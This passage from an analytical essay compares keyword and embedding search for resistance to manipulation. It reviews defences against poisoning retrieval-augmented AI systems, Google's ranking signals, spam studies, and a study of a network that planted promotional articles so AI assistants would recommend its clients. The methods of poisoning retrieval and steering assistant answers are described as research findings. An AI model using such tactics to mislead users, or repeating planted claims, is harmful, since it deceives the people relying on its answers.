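None of the attacks was designed to get past the defences. The language model that wrote the fluent rewrites was trained to fool the embedding model, keep the original message and avoid copying the query, but it was not rewarded for getting past RAGPart or RAGMask. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that beating RAGPart would require fragments with unusually long vectors, which an engine could detect. That may be true if the attacker controls only one fragment, but an attacker who writes the whole page doesn't need long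 vectors.

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026) tested their method, *ProGRank*, against an informed attacker. It scores each passage 20 times, each time dropping random tokens and switching off random parts of the network. On each run it computes how the similarity score would respond to small changes in a few of the model's weights. If the responses vary a lot from run to run, the passage's high score probably depends on a few fragile tokens, and ProGRank lowers it.

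The table gives the share of questions on which the attacker's false answer appeared, as judged by a language model. The figures are averages over three poisoning methods.

| Questions | No defence | ProGRank | ProGRank against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 91.2% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Natural Questions | 75.6% | 0% | 3.4% |
| MS MARCO | 89.1% | 0% | 1.9% |

These are the best results of any defence here, and the only ones in which knowing about the defence barely helped the attacker. But the test conditions were favourable, because each query had only 50 clean passages and a passage that ProGRank demoted could easily fall out of the top five. Nobody has tried the method on a full collection. It took 4.7 seconds per query on average, which is too slow for ordinary web search.

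ProGRank also reduces accuracy somewhat on questions that nobody has attacked. On HotpotQA, a score for the overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.440 to 0.304, and a similar score on MS MARCO fell from 0.235 to 0.202. But the share of exact answers on Natural Questions rose from 17.5% to 22.5%.

ProGRank looks for fragile matches, and Yin, Qi and Cheng say they don't expect every poisoned passage to have one. A fluent page on the searcher's subject gets its score from the whole text, so ProGRank probably won't demote it, even if it's spam.

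### Text that is on topic and false

Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that no defence at the retrieval stage can catch a document that is relevant but false, such as one that says the capital of France is Berlin. The traps in Wang and colleagues' collection are harmless examples of this kind of document. BM25 did better on that collection because its questions contained exact terms, but someone writing a deliberately false document can include those terms too.

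Catching a false document requires a language model to check its claims. ShieldRAG does this with about nine model calls per question, and takes nearly five times as long as usual to run. In one example, two planted documents gave the number of seasons of the television series *The O.C.* as five. ShieldRAG's second search found nothing to support them, and the model answered four from its training.

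That works for facts the model already has. Many of the benchmark questions ask about such facts, and GPT-4o answered 82% to 94% of the questions correctly with no documents. If someone asks about a product released last month, or one like the invented phone brand in Ben-Tov and Sharif's test, the model has nothing to compare the pages with, and the seller may have written most of them.

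## What happens on live search engines

Most of the evidence so far comes from fixed collections of text, where nobody earned money from a high rank. On a live engine, authors earn money from ranking high, and the engine's owner can respond with filters, penalties and human reviewers. Spam in Google's results is weak evidence about keyword ranking alone, because Google ranks by much more than keywords. Google is still the obvious engine to study, since it had 89.2% of the US search market in 2020 and Exa's argument uses it as the example of a keyword engine.

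### How Google ranks pages

The US government's antitrust case against Google produced an unusually detailed public account of how Google ranks pages. The September 2025 ruling on remedies (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) describes a layered system. Google crawls trillions of pages, scores them, and tries to keep spam-heavy pages out of its index. For the remaining pages, it computes simple measurements called signals, such as how often people clicked on a page after a particular query. It combines these into larger signals and uses the top-level ones to compute the final score.

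The table lists some of these signals, with the tactics an author might try against each.

| Signal | What it uses | How an author might try to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Query words | The text of the page and the query | Repeat the words |
| RankEmbed | Embeddings of the page and the query | Write text close in meaning to the query |
| Quality | PageRank and other measures, few of them based on user data | Buy links or an expired domain |
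| Popularity | Apparently visits in the Chrome browser and the number of links | Send fake visitors, add links |
| Navboost | Past clicks on the page for the same query | Fake clicks |

Google trains RankEmbed, an embedding-based ranking model, on records of past searches and scores from human raters. An internal Google document describes embedding-based retrieval as "effective at semantic matching of docs and queries". RankEmbed helped most with rare queries, and it gave better results than earlier ranking models even though Google trained it on a hundredth of the data.

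Navboost, by contrast, is essentially a huge table that records which results people clicked for each query, and it holds 13 months of data. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much click data. Google's guide to its ranking systems doesn't mention clicks.

Google's engineers can also patch individual weaknesses. The guide describes a system that stops a domain name like "best-places-to-eat-lunch" from earning too much credit for matching a query. According to a trial exhibit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*, engineers built almost every signal by hand, apart from two systems based on language models, and can analyse and adjust the hand-built signals. The laboratory comparisons leave out this advantage of simple keyword signals. If an author exploits a formula, an engineer can see why the exploit works and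 change a threshold, whereas fixing a neural network may mean retraining it.

A spam page at the top of Google's results has got past several kinds of scoring and a spam detector, and its rank alone doesn't show which of them failed. Google has matched queries to pages by concept for about a decade and still has spam, but much of that spam may rank because of links or clicks, so it isn't clear evidence that embeddings are easy to game.

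### Spam in Google's results

The best-known study, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), tracked 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the results were pages that earn commission on links to shops (affiliate marketing), although only a small share of product reviews on the web do. Pages that used more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text. Spam kept entering and leaving the results as the engines and the spammers adjusted to each other.

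Bevendorff and colleagues also ran a baseline search system over ClueWeb22, a large research copy of the web, and it returned less affiliate content than the live engines. One likely reason is that nobody writes pages to rank on a research system. The study covers only product reviews and can't separate keyword scoring from the other things commercial engines use.

More recent accounts of spam on Google come largely from people in the SEO trade, and they are better evidence of what spammers do than of how well it works. In Search Engine Journal's *Why Google's Spam Problem Is Getting Worse*, written in late 2025, Harry Clarkson-Bennett, SEO director at *The Telegraph*, calls keyword stuffing "a little old hat". The tactics he considers most successful are expired domains, networks of sites that link to one another, and mass-produced AI pages. In one example, somebody bought the domain of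 London Road Safety and turned it into a single page of betting sites. The page's text can hardly explain its rank, since anyone could have published the same list on a new domain. It probably ranked because of the old site's links and reputation, so scoring the text by embeddings wouldn't have stopped it.

Google's rules on third-party pages that borrow a well-known site's reputation could help researchers measure how much that reputation raises a page's rank. Outside the European Economic Area, a human reviewer can penalise the pages. Inside it, Google may instead treat them as separate from the main site, so that they rank on their own merits. Because the separation doesn't change the text, any fall in rank afterwards would show roughly how much the host's reputation had contributed. Researchers would need to know when the separation happened and rule out other changes.

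Google's spam detection runs constantly. When Google makes a notable improvement to it, the company announces a "spam update". Himpfen (2026), in *Google Begins Rolling Out March 2026 Spam Update Across Search*, mentions one in August 2025, and there have been several more in 2026:

- The first took less than a day, on 24 and 25 March. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026), it didn't target link spam or the abuse of a host site's reputation.
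- The second began on 24 June. PPC Land's *Google's June 2026 spam update is live* (2026) reports that Google didn't disclose which kinds of spam it targeted.
- The third ran from 18 to 21 August, according to Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026), and applied to all languages and regions.
- *User First Intelligence* (2026), a paper on measuring search traffic, dates another to September.

Clarkson-Bennett complained that Google was investing less in traditional search, and counted four ranking updates in 2025, compared with seven in 2024. The pace of spam updates in 2026 doesn't fit that complaint very well, though the number of updates is a poor measure of how much spam they remove. Outsiders also can't easily tell from such short announcements whether the main problem was repeated keywords, bought links or generated text.

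In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also cover the AI-written answers in its search results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) says this added no new rules. Existing rules already let Google remove mass-produced keyword pages, however high they score.

Outside researchers may find this harder to measure in future. Google's policies prohibit automated queries that check rankings, and *User First Intelligence* cites trade reports that since September 2026 Google has served altered result pages to software it suspects of sending them. Estimates of the share of affected pages range from 5% to 20%, depending on the tracking company. A study like Bevendorff and colleagues' could now record results that no ordinary user saw.

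### Writing pages for AI answers

AI assistants give sellers another reason to manipulate retrieval. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or placing pages so that the assistants use them in their answers. A page may have to get past a retriever, a reranker and the answering model, but most experiments test only some of these stages.

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) gave the practice its name in *GEO*. For each query, they took the top five Google results and had a language model write an answer from them. They rewrote one of the five pages and measured how much more of the answer drew on it. Adding quotations, statistics or citations worked best, with gains of up to 40%. Keyword stuffing did little or nothing, and on the answer engine Perplexity it made pages about 10% less visible.

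Aggarwal and colleagues chose the five pages before the model read them, so the edits couldn't change what the search engine retrieved. The result shows that repeating keywords doesn't help a page with an answering model, but not whether BM25 or an embedding model would have ranked the stuffed page higher.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), which covers product recommendations and question answering, reported weaker results for rewriting. Most of the specialised methods it tested were ineffective, and many made a page do worse. Placing the page earlier in the text that the model reads, which is what ordinary SEO tries to do, worked much better. Gains also shrank as more competitors adopted the same method. These experiments also mostly concern the answering model, but they imply that the order set by retrieval and reranking still matters a great deal.

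In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a generative engine optimization (GEO) service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this test and a much larger commercial operation. The broadcast shows that planted pages got through every stage from retrieval to the final answer. However, a fictitious product is an easy case because no honest page exists to compete with or contradict the planted ones.

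To find the operation, Tang and colleagues paid a GEO vendor for two articles about a company they had invented. They started from the accounts that published the articles, searched for other clients those accounts promoted, and then looked for more accounts promoting the same clients. They kept accounts that showed signs of coordination, such as copying titles or posting about a client within a day of other accounts. People who checked a sample of these accounts judged that 92% belonged in the network.

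Researchers identified 3,755 accounts on three Chinese publishing platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published about 466,000 articles that appeared to be advertisements, mostly for ordinary goods and services. The median account on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, had nine followers, so these articles evidently depend on search engines and assistants to find readers.

Many of the articles use simple tactics. Listicles, which rank the products in a category and usually put the client first, grew from 16% of advertisements from the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Among listicle titles from 2026, 63% promised a top-ten or similar ranking, 51% included the year, and 50% repeated the query's keyword. Repeating the searcher's words in a title should help a page rank under BM25, and Tamber and Lin found that it also helps under embeddings, at least for pages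 that already rank well. So we can't tell from the tactic's popularity which kind of scoring these assistants use.

Tang and colleagues then put ten buyers' questions to nine assistants and checked who had written the pages the assistants cited. For the nine questions that asked for products in a category, accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 different pages that could be retrieved. Counting every page that mentions the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. In a second test, with 14 other clients, Tang and colleagues counted how often the answers named the client and how often the answers named a leading brand in the same category. All figures in the table are percentages.

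| Assistant | Cited pages by network accounts | Cited pages by the network or naming the client | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the category leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18 | 38 | 46 | 76 |
| Metaso | 5 | 25 | not measured | not measured |
| Gemini | 2 | 18 | 64 | 79 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 16 | 43 | 62 |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0 | 15 | 38 | 67 |
| 360 AI Search | 1 | 15 | 74 | 64 |
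| Google AI Mode | 0 | 13 | 57 | 62 |
| Google AI Overviews | 2 | 13 | 59 | 71 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 5 | 36 | 64 |

Baidu's assistant stands out, apparently because of where the articles appear. It took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform, and none from Bilibili. At least one assistant cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had promoted the clients in the test, but only 4 of the 391 Bilibili accounts that had promoted the same clients. An engine that favours its own platform would produce this pattern with either keyword or embedding scoring, so Baidu's choice of sources is the first place to look for a fault.

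The figures for how often answers named the network's clients are harder to interpret. Across eight assistants, answers named the clients 52% of the time and the category leaders 68% of the time. That is a high rate for little-known brands, but some of them also have genuine coverage. Clients that published more articles weren't named more often, which weakens the case for buying articles in bulk. In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time if at least one cited page mentioned it, and 15% of the time if none did. This suggests that retrieving pages that mention a client makes an answer more likely to name it, but Tang and colleagues didn't remove any articles to see whether the answers changed.

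Answering models also differ in how readily they repeat promotional claims. A network article called a client's bicycle brand the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Baidu's Wenxin repeated this in two of three runs, and Gemini repeated it too. Google's AI Overviews gave the title to an established rival and attributed the client's claim to commercial promotion. In another case, 19 of 25 answers about a stock-advice company mentioned that a regulator had penalised it, although the network had published articles defending the company.

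The network kept adapting as well. After the March broadcast used ranked lists as its main example, titles with rankings fell from 50% of the main Bilibili accounts' advertisements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles that pose a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. This may be because clients wanted different articles, but a filter trained to catch ranked lists would still have missed more and more of the network's output. Tang and colleagues recommend looking at the accounts, because copied titles and same-week posting continued when the style of the articles changed. A score that compares one page with one query can't detect this coordination, whether it uses word counts or embeddings.

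### Optimising for embeddings

SEO practitioners already try to optimise for embeddings. iPullRank's *The Evolution of Information Retrieval*, a chapter in an SEO agency's manual, says that success depends on "occupying the right neighborhoods in embedding space". It recommends publishing a lot of connected material on a subject so that the whole site's embedding is close to those of relevant queries. The manual presents no experiment to show that this works, and its account of how Google embeds sites and authors goes well beyond what the court ruling establishes. It does show that Bryk was right to expect publishers to optimise for meaning.

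Marie Haynes, an SEO consultant, expanded a query into the smaller questions a searcher might also have, then wrote clear, concise answers to each. The aim was to place the page near the query and all its variations in Google's embedding space. The pages often rose in the rankings. Some kept their positions, but in "quite a few cases" they lost all their gains after a short while.

Haynes now thinks the method can backfire. On this account, Google uses embeddings to predict whether a page will satisfy searchers, then checks the prediction against what they do. If they click on something else or come straight back to the results, the ranking systems lower their estimate of the page. A page that keeps ranking high and disappointing people could end up lower than if its author had never optimised it.

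The court's account makes the first half of this plausible, since Navboost records clicks by query and stores more than a year of them. Haynes makes clear that the second half is a guess. Competitors might have copied the pages or improved their own, or Google might have changed its ranking for unrelated reasons. Haynes didn't compare the optimised pages with similar ones left alone, so it's unclear which explanation accounts for the lost positions.

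If Haynes is right that clicks protect Google against embedding tactics, engines without a large human audience would lack much of that protection. Exa sells results to software, and an AI agent that reads ten pages doesn't leave the same record as a person who clicks on one and returns dissatisfied. Exa can still learn from customers' complaints or measure whether its results lead to correct answers, but it might take longer to notice a seller's misleading page. Clicks are also an imperfect defense, because spammers can fake them, a tactic Clarkson-Bennett lists, and a page can please searchers while telling them something false.

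Haynes reports that Gary Illyes of Google said knowing about vector search would give a site no advantage. John Mueller, also of Google, later wrote that optimising sites for embeddings is "literally" keyword stuffing. But Google has an interest in telling people that manipulation doesn't work.

### Little spam or little incentive

No live engine ranks by embeddings alone and attracts as many motivated attackers as Google. Exa's results have come from a mixture of methods. The closest example may be FastSearch, which Google uses to supply its Gemini models with web pages. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, FastSearch relies on the RankEmbed signals and retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Google Search, which makes it faster but lowers the quality of its results. It would still be a poor test of whether embedding-based search resists spam, because Google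 already filters spam from its index and doesn't give outside customers the ranked list, so they can't count the spam in it.

An engine may have little spam because few people try to manipulate it. Suppose a seller earns two cents whenever a page ranks first for a relevant search, and getting it there costs $300. On an engine with 5,000 such searches a day, the seller makes $100 a day and recovers the $300 in three days. On an engine with ten, the seller makes 20 cents a day, and recovering the $300 takes more than four years. The seller would ignore the second engine even if it were just as easy to manipulate.

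Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT handled about 1.2 billion queries a day, Gemini 140 million and Perplexity 30 million, though not all of these involved a web search. Ecosia shows only about 500,000 Exa summaries a day, so an SEO practitioner with limited time has an obvious reason to start with the larger services.

A small engine's crawler still finds plenty of spam that people wrote for Google. If Exa kept those pages out of its results, that would be evidence that it resists tactics aimed at another engine, but it wouldn't show how well Exa would resist authors who wrote for it and watched what it returned. Clean results from an engine that few people target therefore can't settle whether embedding-based search is harder to game, though the weak incentive to target such an engine doesn't show that embedding-based search is easy to game.

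Incentives could change quickly if assistants send more buyers to sellers, or if one retrieval service supplies many assistants. The network that Tang and colleagues studied already sells access to AI answers, and its vendors advertise through it. When AI assistants were asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers included at least one that the network promotes.

The antitrust case may also make future comparisons harder to interpret. The court decided that Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain data about its index, including a spam score for each page but not Google's quality or popularity signals. A competitor could use those scores to avoid crawling spam. If it then ranked the remaining pages by embeddings, some of its apparent resistance to SEO would come from Google's spam detection.
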